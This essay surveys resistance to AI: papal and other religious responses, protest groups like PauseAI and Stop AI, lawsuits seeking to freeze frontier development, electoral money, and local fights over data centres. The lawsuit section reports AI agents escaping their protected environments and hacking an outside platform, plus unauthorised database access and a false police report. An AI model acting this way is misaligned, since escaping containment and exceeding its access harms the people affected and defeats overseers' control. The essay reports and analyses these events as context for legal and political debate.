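The most prominent religious text on the subject is the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out teaching for the Church and often for everyone else. Leo signed this one, his first, on 15 May, and the Vatican released it ten days later. The signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter about the misery of industrial workers. The present pope chose his name with that letter in mind, and it is a good guide to the kind of document he has written. Leo XIII told employers to pay a living wage, told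 governments to protect the poor, and defended workers' right to form associations, but he didn't ask anyone to close a factory.

*Magnifica Humanitas* means "magnificent humanity", and its stated subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Pope Leo XIV wants people to "disarm" AI. This demand is partly about weapons, but he has used the word more broadly since his election in May 2025, when he asked journalists to disarm communication by ridding it of prejudice, resentment and hatred. In the same sense, people disarm AI when they stop using it to dominate or kill others, and they can go on using it for other things.

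In a message in January 2026, Leo also warned about "overly affectionate" chatbots and the people who come to depend on them, which places a demand on the companies that design chatbots and, to some extent, on users. The Rome Declaration, which the Vatican promoted in July, is aimed mainly at governments and armies. According to Religion Watch's *On/File*, Cardinal Baldassare Reina insisted when presenting it that decisions about life and death must stay under meaningful human control. His concern with who controls AI implies that he does not want it to disappear.

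The Pope's position is therefore closer to that of a trade union leader than to Samuel Butler's war to the death against machines. This makes it easier for governments and companies to agree with him, but endorsing principles means little until one of them stops somebody from doing something profitable. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was at the Vatican when Leo presented the letter, according to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas*. In the same week as the bishops' letter on personhood, Christian reported that technology leaders had announced ten principles for AI that echo Leo's call to put human dignity first.

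### Other faiths

The Southern Baptists asked for caution earlier than the Pope. Their policy commission issued a statement of principles in 2019, and in 2023 delegates to their annual meeting passed a resolution that called for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI but also welcomed "unprecedented opportunities for advancement", as Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* reports. The subject was much more prominent by June 2026, but none of the 11 resolutions in Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) was about AI itself. The closest was a reminder that digital tools cannot replace a congregation that meets in person.

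Jewish leaders' positions range from using AI to calling for its abolition. Rabbi Aharon Harel uses AI almost daily but refuses to treat it as an authority on Jewish law, according to *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026). This type of religious objection is common but narrow, since it concerns who may give rulings and not the technology itself. Many Muslim scholars likewise object to people taking religious rulings from a chatbot, because a ruling needs a qualified scholar who takes responsibility for it.

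The broadest agreement between religions so far is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican launched in 2020. Under its principles, AI systems should be transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in 2023, and Buddhist, Hindu and other Asian religious leaders joined them in Hiroshima in 2024. It does not call for resistance to AI, and Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign. IF20's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity Discussion Draft* (2026), from an interfaith forum that addresses the G20 governments, is similar in tone. It lists dangers to relationships, spiritual life, the environment and peace, then discusses responsible use.

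Some religious traditions don't assume that machines can never be persons. Many Buddhists think of a being as a stream of consciousness with no permanent soul. In a 1987 conversation with scientists, reproduced in *Gentle Bridges* (1992), the Dalai Lama did not rule out that such a stream could one day enter a computer. It would therefore be difficult to unite the world's religions against AI personhood.

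### Communities that refuse or ration AI

Haredi Jews, who follow a strict interpretation of Jewish law, have gone much further than the Pope. Rabbis of the Skver Hasidic movement banned AI soon after ChatGPT appeared, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. On 4 January 2026, the heads of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen religious academies met in Lakewood, New Jersey, and planned a communal fast against AI. In February, senior rabbis of the Gur dynasty forbade any contact with AI and called it "the evil inclination of our generation" (Israel National News, *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In late May, the leader of one of the two branches of Satmar broadcast an emergency address to its institutions around the world. Israel National News quoted him as saying that users were "descending directly into hell".

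In *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, Keene collected several of the Lakewood rabbis' arguments from people who were there. Many Haredim carry "kosher" phones with no web browser, but AI services that work by text message still let uncensored information through. The rabbis also argued that people who get used to an agreeable chatbot become worse at living with disagreeable humans, including their spouses. Their most distinctive argument was about *ameilut*, or toil. "It's not just end result," one leader told Keene. "It's the process." The medieval commentator Rashi taught that a religious life consists of labouring over the Torah, so in the rabbis' view a machine that supplies a finished interpretation removes the holy part.

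Better technology would not resolve that last objection, because a more accurate chatbot would tempt people to skip more of the work. In *The Jewish Case Against AI*, Byron (2026) notes that the argument is close to objections on the secular left. Teachers who want students to write their own essays make nearly the same point without referring to the soul.

Keene is sceptical that a total ban would hold, and the community's experience with the internet supports him. In 2012 about 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis denounce the internet. The rabbis originally wanted a complete ban but settled for filters, and online trade now supports much of the community. Other Haredim mocked the Lakewood meeting. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) reports that AI has already spread in Israel through restricted phones and filtered networks, and that people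 use it to ask about faith, sex and military service. They might otherwise have taken these questions to a rabbi or not dared to ask them, so AI also competes with the rabbis.

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America known for their horse-drawn buggies, ration technology differently. Each of some 2,600 American congregations makes its own rules about devices, according to a New York Magazine article that Ethics Alarms' *Amish Integrity Nope Amish Hypocrisy* (2026) quotes with some scorn. According to Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (2026), members consider whether a device would draw them closer to God and each other or pull them away, then agree on a rule and keep it. Amish leaders told Ems (*How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*) that new technology might weaken people's sense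 of purpose, a concern close to the rabbis' worry about toil.

Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old in Holmes County, Ohio, belongs to a church that bans smartphones. When he had to research an excavator for his employer, he rang ChatGPT's telephone number on a flip phone. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* retells the story and adds an estimate by Marcus Yoder, of a local Amish and Mennonite heritage centre, that fewer than half of the area's Amish have internet access and fewer than a tenth of those have tried generative AI. That would be fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000, or under 5%, though the total includes children. By comparison, 49% of American adults use chatbots.

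An Amish church that allows phone calls to ChatGPT but forbids screens is not being hypocritical, because its rule is meant to protect family life rather than to exclude the newest technology. Its members think that a screen in every pocket does more damage than a phone call. They may be wrong about that, but they decided more deliberately than most users of AI do.

Neither community has slowed AI down. Their combined membership is tiny compared with the billion or more people who use AI, and their absence will not matter to developers. They have shown that a group can restrict a technology for decades if its members eat, worship and marry together. But this takes a lot of work, and the restrictions weaken where people need the technology to earn a living.

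### What religion could add to a movement

The free-rider problem is smaller in a congregation because members already meet every week, notice who stays at home, and often believe they owe a duty to God whatever the odds of success. Black churches gave the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56 its meeting halls, much of its money and a leader in Martin Luther King. A place to gather matters even more under a repressive ruler. Monday prayers at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig grew into the East German marches of October 1989, because a church was one of the few places where people could see how many others were unhappy. A government with AI surveillance could monitor who attends, but it would still have to decide whether to arrest people for praying.

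Religious leaders can also reach large audiences. At the launch of the Rome Declaration, the physicist and Nobel laureate Brian Schmidt said he might reach a million people while the Pope could reach two billion, a figure that includes non-Catholics, since there are about 1.4 billion Catholics. But people who hear a pope don't always obey him. Many Catholics have used contraception for decades despite papal teaching against it.

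Churches have some influence over companies through their investments. In 1971 the Episcopal Church used its shares in General Motors to press the company to leave apartheid South Africa, and religious investors have filed shareholder resolutions ever since. Such pressure can be slow to work, as General Motors stayed until 1986.

Believers can also seek legal exemptions on grounds of conscience. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), it ruled that an employer must accommodate a worker's religious practice unless the cost to the business would be substantial. A worker who sincerely believes that using a chatbot is sinful therefore has a legal argument that a worker who merely dislikes chatbots lacks. But such exemptions cover only the people who abstain and don't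 stop others from using AI.

Religious objections have had their clearest political effect so far in American fights over AI regulation. Members of the Faith Family Technology Network wrote letters from faith leaders against proposals to stop the states from regulating AI, and worked behind the scenes with the team of Steve Bannon's podcast, according to *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, an article in Time. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one such proposal from a budget bill. Governors and child safety groups had also opposed it, so the network can claim only part of the credit. The network was useful mainly because it could reach Republicans, who were less likely to listen to the other critics.

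### What holds religion back

It is difficult for church leaders to preach against AI when they use it to help with their sermons. About 60% of American church leaders use AI at least a few times a month and 24% never do, according to Valencia's *Pastors use AI but fear impact on spiritual guidance, study finds*. Barna's *How Church Leaders Are Using AI (And What Concerns Them Most)* reports that only 5% of churches have guidelines on it.

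Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI's Impact on Christianity* reports that 61% of the 1,200 Protestant churchgoers surveyed by Lifeway Research in September 2025 were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. The figure was 67% among people with evangelical beliefs and 55% among the rest, a gap too large to be chance in a sample of that size. But the same churchgoers split almost evenly, 44% to 43%, on whether a pastor may use AI to prepare a sermon. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* describes two Barna surveys from late 2025 which similarly found that most pastors and practising Christians had this worry but went on using AI.

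None of these figures shows that religious people oppose AI more than others do. Lifeway asked churchgoers about a danger to Christianity, which an atheist would have little reason to fear. Pew asked Americans in general a broader question, and 52% said they were more concerned than excited about AI. Barna found that practising Christians use AI more often than most Americans, both at home and at work.

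Politics also complicates the comparison, because frequent churchgoers in the United States lean Republican, and Republicans are less likely than Democrats to think AI is developing too quickly. A simple comparison could therefore show religious Americans as less opposed to AI even if faith made each of them more opposed. A pollster would have to ask believers and non-believers the same question about slowing AI, then compare people of similar age and party. Until someone does, the safest guess is that religion affects people's reasons for objecting more than it affects how many object.

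AI companies have also started to consult religious leaders. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that Anthropic met religious thinkers in March 2026 to help refine the written principles it uses to train its model Claude. A few weeks later, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met leaders of several faiths in New York for a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, according to AP's *Religion Emerges as Unlikely Guide in Push for Ethical AI* (2026). Clergy who take part may get a model that behaves better. They may also become less willing to campaign against a company that listens to them, and a company could value the meetings for either reason.

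### Worldviews on the other side

Some people have moral reasons to want advanced AI, or to consider its interests alongside those of humans. Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. About 60 million people die each year, perhaps 40 million of them from diseases of old age. If a superintelligence could cure those diseases, each year of delay would mean about 40 million preventable deaths, which is a serious moral objection to a moratorium.

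The same arithmetic can support a delay, though. Forty million is 0.5% of the eight billion people alive. If a year's pause cut the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point, it would prevent more deaths than it caused, even if the cure would work at once for everybody. So a transhumanist who thinks the risk is high and that a pause would reduce it should want one, and some do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for defeating death since the 1990s, called for an international ban on superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares.

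A smaller group thinks that machines may rightly succeed humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines our "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. In a 2023 talk, "AI Succession", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that the handover is inevitable and that people should prepare for it without fear. Supporters of this view value intelligence, or what it achieves, regardless of the material it runs on. Parents accept that their children will replace them and often hope to be surpassed.

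Comparing AI successors to our children is generous in a way, but it leaves out a good deal. Parents usually live out their lives before their children replace them, and they know that their children have feelings. If the successors had no inner experience, they could fill the galaxy with machinery and nobody would be there to enjoy it. Even if succession were inevitable, that would be no reason to approve of it, just as we have no reason to approve of death because it has been inevitable so far.

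Concern for the welfare of AI systems starts from uncertainty about whether they have inner experience. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, so companies should start checking. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* sets out the case for legal rights, arguing that people can mistreat AI systems if they can suffer, and that earlier groups without rights were better off once the law recognised them. It also mentions that more than a hundred people attended a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic had retired.

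Concern for AI can be a motive for resisting its construction. Rabbi Moise Navon, a former senior engineer at the car technology company Mobileye, described one of Anthropic's meetings with religious figures to the Israeli news site ynet (2026). He said he told the company that if it believes Claude is human, it is in effect employing slaves. Anthropic could avoid this objection by being sure that Claude is a mere tool, or by paying it and letting it leave. Otherwise, the safest course would be not to build such a thing. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger reached roughly that conclusion in 2021, when he proposed a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it.

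Many people don't fit de Garis's theory that humanity will split into Cosmists, who build advanced AI, and Terrans, who forbid it. Yudkowsky shares the Cosmists' hopes but supports the Terrans' policy. The Pope wants to keep the technology, although his view of human dignity is a Terran one. In surveys by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to non-human minds, 71% of Americans agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. These figures add up to 134%, so roughly a third of the public or more must hold both views.

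AI personhood could still divide people more sharply, because a system either has rights or it doesn't, and people who love a chatbot may not accept that it is legally property. Americans have had two earlier disputes about who counts as a person. They have fought over abortion for more than fifty years, which has led to several murders but no war. The dispute over slavery ended in civil war, but each side had state governments, territory and an army, and so far nobody has any of these to use in defense of a chatbot.

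## Protest, lawsuits and votes

Laiba Rehman campaigns against advanced AI, although she has a transhumanist's reason to want it. According to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, she lost her religious faith, became preoccupied with death, and began studying biology alongside astrophysics in the hope of extending human life. She then came to believe that AI could kill everyone within two years. She has paused her degree at the University of Leicester and volunteers for PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems. Very few of the people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast have done anything like this.

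### The campaign groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. The group wants an international treaty to stop the training of more powerful general-purpose AI systems until developers can show that these systems are safe. Its members lobby politicians, hand out leaflets and hold rallies. Its code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law, which rules out sit-ins and blockades.

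Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and wanted to go further. They helped to start Stop AI, a San Francisco group that demands a permanent worldwide ban on AI that matches or surpasses human abilities (Morgan, 2026). Its members have blocked the entrances of AI companies' offices and chained the doors shut. They hoped to use the resulting trial to put the extinction risk to a jury. In November 2025, an investigator walked on stage at a public event to serve OpenAI's Sam Altman with a subpoena to testify.

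The same month, Stop AI nearly collapsed. Its new leader, Matthew Hall, wanted to talk less about extinction because he thought people who were frightened "just kind of shut down". Kirchner objected, demanded access to the group's money, and hit Hall when he didn't get it. According to Hall, Kirchner also said he had given up on non-violence. The group expelled Kirchner, and a member's warning to the police led OpenAI to lock down its offices. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing three months later. PauseAI quickly announced that it had no connection with him.

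Roger Hallam, a founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion, announced the British group Pull the Plug in February 2026. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the group calls for "greater democratic oversight and regulation" but, despite its name, does not ask anyone to switch AI off. It complains about surveillance, misinformation, copyright theft, data centres and environmental damage, and does not mention extinction.

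### How many people turn up

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter, who had left Stop AI the month before, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. He wanted the company to stop its work on general AI at once. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. He asked only that the company publicly promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week, while Reichstadter lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. Several news outlets covered the strikes, but neither company responded.

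The best-known hunger strikers, such as the suffragettes, were prisoners, so the government was responsible for keeping them alive and had to choose between force-feeding them, releasing them and letting them die. A company has no such duty to someone on hunger strike outside its office, so it can wait.

Marches have been larger, though still small:

| Date | Place | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | 2 |
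| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | about 60 |
| 28 February 2026 | OpenAI and other offices, London | a few hundred |
| 21 March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | about 200 |
| 21 November 2026 | London | about 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | hundreds |

The first row is the earliest protest by PauseAI's British branch. Its director, Joseph Miller, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that another campaigner had organised it and he was the only person to show up. The November figure comes from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), and PauseAI called that rally its largest yet. Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug organised the December march. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) also put that crowd in the hundreds, and it appeared in Socialist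 Worker, which had no motive to understate the turnout.

Miller describes PauseAI's growth as exponential. It went from two people to 1,000 in a little over three years, which is about nine doublings, or one every four or five months. At that rate, a million people would march in about four years, but early doublings are easy because two people only have to persuade two friends. It is more useful to compare the 1,000 with the 65,000 or more people who marched in Washington after Three Mile Island.

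Sign-ups have grown much faster than crowds. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's British campaign within days in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and newspaper reports that AI agents had hacked companies. Even if only 20,000 joined and everyone at the November rally was a new recruit, 19 out of 20 recruits did not attend. Olson's theory would predict this, since typing in an email address takes almost no effort. Organisers can still invite everyone who signed up to the next rally.

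### Bannon, Rice and a one-sentence ban

Signing a declaration takes little effort, so signatures are weak evidence of commitment, but they are better evidence of who is willing to appear beside whom. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, also signed, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

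All these people can agree with the statement because it is short and leaves out everything they would argue about. It does not specify who decides that scientists have reached a consensus, how anyone would measure public support, or what would happen to a country that went ahead anyway.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which followed in March 2026, is more specific. It has five themes: keeping humans in charge, preventing concentrations of power, protecting human experience, preserving liberty, and making companies answer for harm. It repeats the ban on superintelligence and also demands off-switches on powerful systems and a ban on systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves or resist shutdown. Bannon and Rice both signed again. The themes of power and liberty appeal to both conservatives and socialists who distrust technology companies, though the two groups would disagree about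 whether the state should take over the power the companies lose.

### Where the alliance splits

The deepest division is between people who fear extinction and people who object to what AI is doing now. A superintelligence that was certain never to harm anyone would remove PauseAI's main objection. But if the company that built it used it to do most of the world's paid work and kept the profits, that would be close to the worst case for Pull the Plug. A law that made data centres run on clean power and developers pay artists would meet some of Pull the Plug's demands, but it would do nothing about a rogue AI.

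The groups also disagree about who the enemy is. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of Stop AI's organisers, told Morgan that the problem was "corporations running the world" and that for her the campaign was about being "anti-fascist". When she met Morgan, she was on her way to a protest against Trump's immigration policy, which Bannon strongly supports. Kaufmyn and Bannon both want to stop the frontier developers, but they seem unlikely to work together. On the December march, Pull the Plug offered people a choice of climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs. This probably helps recruit people who already go on marches, but it probably also puts off most of the conservatives in the AP-NORC poll who think AI is developing too quickly.

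Some campaigners against present harms also think that talk of extinction distracts people from them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks and others read about immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Reading a few headlines is a mild treatment, and a movement still has to divide its money and its members' time between the two issues. Still, the result is a reason for campaigners on the two issues to stop treating each other as rivals for public attention.

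Stop AI has tried to combine warnings about extinction with other concerns. Kaufmyn said its members now talk more about surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses. A broader message attracts more people but makes the demand less clear.

### The suit to halt frontier development

In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts asked AI developers to pause voluntarily for six months, but none did. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want two orders, which would still allow the companies to sell their existing systems. One would stop each company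 from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day the nonprofits sued. The other would stop AI systems from running or directing research into more capable ones.

The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets a court order a business to stop them. The word "unlawful" brings in other laws, so a company that breaks one of those in the course of business usually breaks this one too. The argument goes roughly like this:

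1. It is unlawful to create a public nuisance, which means interfering with the health of a community or its use of property.
2. The companies' systems have already broken into other people's computers, and more capable systems could do far worse.
3. The companies know that they cannot reliably control these systems.
4. Developing more capable ones is therefore an unlawful business practice, and a court can forbid it.

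Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) starts with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform. OpenAI found out only days later. The plaintiffs also cite further cases, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

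For the third step they rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They quote Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and the estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite a document that Anthropic filed for its share sale in the same week, in which it warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Luccioni and LaCroix suspect that such warnings are just a form of advertising. Even if they are right, the warnings may end up costing the companies a lot of money.

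Private plaintiffs suing under this law must also show that they themselves lost money or property. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna.

The plaintiffs will find it hardest to get from the second step to the fourth. Judges usually fit an order to the harm, so if a company's agents hack people, the natural order is to make the company contain them. A freeze on capability goes much further. The judge would have to decide what "more capable" means for a system that is better at chemistry and worse at chess, and might well conclude that this is a job for legislators. California courts have applied public nuisance law to products, in a case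 that made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes. But that paint was already on the walls, whereas most of the harm in this case has not happened yet. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling and no response from any defendant as of 13 November.

Research on earlier disputes suggests why the plaintiffs chose this route and why it may fail. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which people challenged those responsible for an AI system. Challengers tended to win quickly when the harm had already happened, someone was clearly to blame, and there was an easy alternative. For example, in 2020 British students forced the government to drop an algorithm that had marked down their exam results and use their teachers' grades instead. The 2023 pause letter had famous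 supporters and wide publicity, but the harms were in the future and the demand threatened the whole industry's business. Pi and colleagues chose cases for variety, so their study can't show how often challenges succeed.

The nonprofits' lawsuits add documented incidents, named defendants and a judge who can enforce an order, all of which the letter lacked. The nonprofits still have not found a cheap alternative for the companies, and they may not have enough time for the lawsuits to work. In one case from the study, people with disabilities in Idaho challenged a formula that cut their care budgets. They won a settlement in 2017, but the state had still not fully carried it out by 2026.

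State governments are better placed to sue, since they have more money and need not prove a loss of their own in the same way. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, according to a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). They want financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models that OpenAI cannot ensure are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, a spokesman said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would resume only with more safeguards. This is the closest any opponent has come to stopping a frontier developer in court, and the pause came before the judge had ruled. The company may have had other reasons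 to pause, though, because Coxon resigned and newspapers reported on OpenAI's agents that same month.

### The midterms and the money

Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026, and Swenson reports that they stressed the need to regulate AI. Their win is weak evidence that voters opposed AI, because the president's party has lost seats in the House of Representatives in nearly every midterm election since the Second World War, whatever the issues. Except in local ballot measures on data centres, voters also could not choose a policy on AI without choosing one on taxes, abortion and immigration.

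The industry had prepared for the election well before most of its opponents. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its founders wanted a single set of light national rules instead of different laws in each state. Meta set up its own funds for state elections. The industry was not united, however, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safety rules.

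Olson's theory fits the industry's side well. A few companies each have billions of dollars at stake in a handful of laws, so they don't need to worry much about free riders. EconoTimes reported in November that Anthropic alone hoped to raise about $64 billion by selling shares, and $100 million is less than 0.2% of that.

Money like this can work without changing many voters' minds about AI. The cryptocurrency industry showed this in 2024, when its main fund, Fairshake, and its allies spent over $130 million, largely on advertisements that attacked or praised candidates on local concerns and did not mention cryptocurrency. Other politicians could see that opposing the industry might bring similar spending against them. The tactic is likely to be less effective on AI, because voters know and care more about AI than they did about cryptocurrency, and candidates can attack rivals for having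 the industry's support. Nobody can measure its full effect from election results, because they don't reflect the bills that legislators were too afraid to propose.

*Artificial Debates*, an essay by a Hungarian-born writer on politics and AI, argues that the industry should fear an ambitious politician. It predicts that one will build a movement around the demand to ban AI, because a ban makes a simpler slogan than a plan for careful regulation. In a British survey of nearly 3,000 adults, the two groups most hostile to AI made up 45% of the population, and even the friendliest group was split between concern and excitement. The essay notes that the United States once banned alcohol, even though many people liked it.

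The comparison with Prohibition gives the argument only limited support. Temperance campaigners had been organising through churches for most of a century before they won, and Americans repealed the ban after 13 years, partly because so many of them broke it. About half of American adults already use chatbots, so a politician would find it much easier to campaign on banning superintelligence, which nobody uses yet, than on banning ChatGPT.

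### Did protest change anything?

Showing that protest changed a policy requires evidence that protesters made the demand first, that an official took it up because of them, and that nothing else explains the change better. Very few cases on record might meet this standard.

The clearest example of a protest having an effect is a small one. In June 2025 PauseAI staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind, which it accused of releasing a model without the safety report that Google had promised governments. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI that made the same complaint. Google denied breaking its promise, and no law followed, but the protest helped bring an obscure complaint to parliamentarians within two months.

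Trazzi went on hunger strike in September 2025 to demand that DeepMind commit to stopping if everyone else did. The following January its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in an interview at Davos that he would support a pause if all the other companies and countries joined. By September 2026 Amodei and other chief executives were calling for a slowdown. Trazzi did not invent the idea, and Hassabis had worried about a race for a long time, but the hunger strike may have made the interviewer more likely to ask about a pause.

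The protests of September 2026 were mostly a response to warnings from AI company insiders and to AI agents that had got loose. Coxon resigned, another Anthropic researcher put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and people then rushed to join PauseAI. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) links that month's protest outside Downing Street to the researcher's estimate. On 29 September OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord agreeing to outside safety checks, with no deadline and no penalty for failing to carry them out. Alarm within the companies and legal pressure from Florida explain the accord better than a few hundred marchers do. Tactics have meanwhile become more confrontational. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* mentions five arrests in November at a protest against Anthropic's share sale. The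 company continued to prepare for the sale.

The campaigners' earlier work may still have been useful. When Coxon's warning made people want to act, PauseAI already had a website, a list of demands and three years' practice at organising protests.

### "If we stop, someone else won't"

The most common objection to all of these campaigns is that restraint only gives the lead to somebody less careful. Companies raise it about their competitors and governments about other countries. OpenAI's spokesman responded to Florida by calling for rules for "the entire AI industry – not just one company", and Reuters reports that the Trump administration has avoided large-scale regulation for fear of losing to China. The objection applies fully to the November lawsuit, because a Californian judge can bind the five American developers but no Chinese ones.

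Whether it is right depends on what the other side would do and on how much winning is worth. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two countries can each race or pause. A catastrophe would cost each of them 1,000 points. Its chance is 10% if both race, 8% if one does and 1% if neither does. Being ahead is worth 50 points and being behind costs 50. The first country can then expect these results:

| | The other pauses | The other races |
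|---|---|---|
| It pauses | −10 | −130 |
| It races | −30 | −100 |

If the other country is going to race, the first does better to race too, so the objection is correct about pausing alone. But if the first country can rely on the other to pause, it does better to pause too. Both countries prefer a joint pause to any other outcome, and they keep racing because they distrust each other. If being ahead is worth more than 70 points, however, each country would want to race even if the other stopped, and an agreement would need inspections and penalties to survive.

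Advocates of an agreement therefore try to change what governments believe they would gain by winning the race and what they can know about each other. They argue that no country wins by building an AI that nobody can control. In the example, being ahead is worth little, because a rogue AI would threaten every country, including the one that built it. This argument will not convince a government that expects to keep control, and most governments probably do expect that.

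Advocates of a treaty to limit AI argue that compliance could be monitored, because the most capable AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from very few factories and sit in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that registered and monitored large collections of chips and banned any training run above 10²⁴ operations. That is about a twentieth of common estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, so the draft would do much more than freeze AI at its current level. It would also restrict some research, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips, and research is far harder to inspect than a building. Even large factories can be hidden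 when a treaty has no inspectors, as they were in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme after it had signed a ban.

Companies can't easily solve the problem among themselves, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers a September suit claiming that four developers coordinated a slowdown that could harm their paying subscribers. Within two months, two groups of plaintiffs had sued frontier developers, the first for agreeing to slow down and the second for refusing to stop. A law requiring a slowdown would largely protect the companies from the first kind of suit and give the second group much of what it wants. It would also bind the competitors each company says it fears, at least those in the same country.

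## Blocking data centres

A town council can often refuse permission for a data centre where OpenAI would train a model, even though it cannot order the company to stop the training. Refusal takes only a majority vote on a zoning application, whereas the nonprofits suing in San Francisco need a judge to accept an untried legal theory.

This makes the data centre the chokepoint that ordinary people can reach. Most factories that make the most advanced chips are in Taiwan, so an American who objects to them has nobody to lobby. A data centre's developer, however, needs a lot from the people who live near the site. According to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), new sites take large amounts of land, water and electricity, and often need new transmission lines or substations. Many of these require a permit from local officials, who hold public hearings and may face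 an election soon afterwards. Neighbours are also the most likely to organise first, according to Olson's theory.

### A campus in Wake County

Natelli Investments, a property developer, wanted to build a data centre on about 190 acres in Wake County, North Carolina. As Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, describes it, the plan was for six buildings about 70 feet tall that would use 250 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 200,000 American homes. It went as follows:

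1. Natelli applied for annexation, which would bring the land inside a town's limits, and for rezoning, which would allow a data centre there. Elected officials decide on both.
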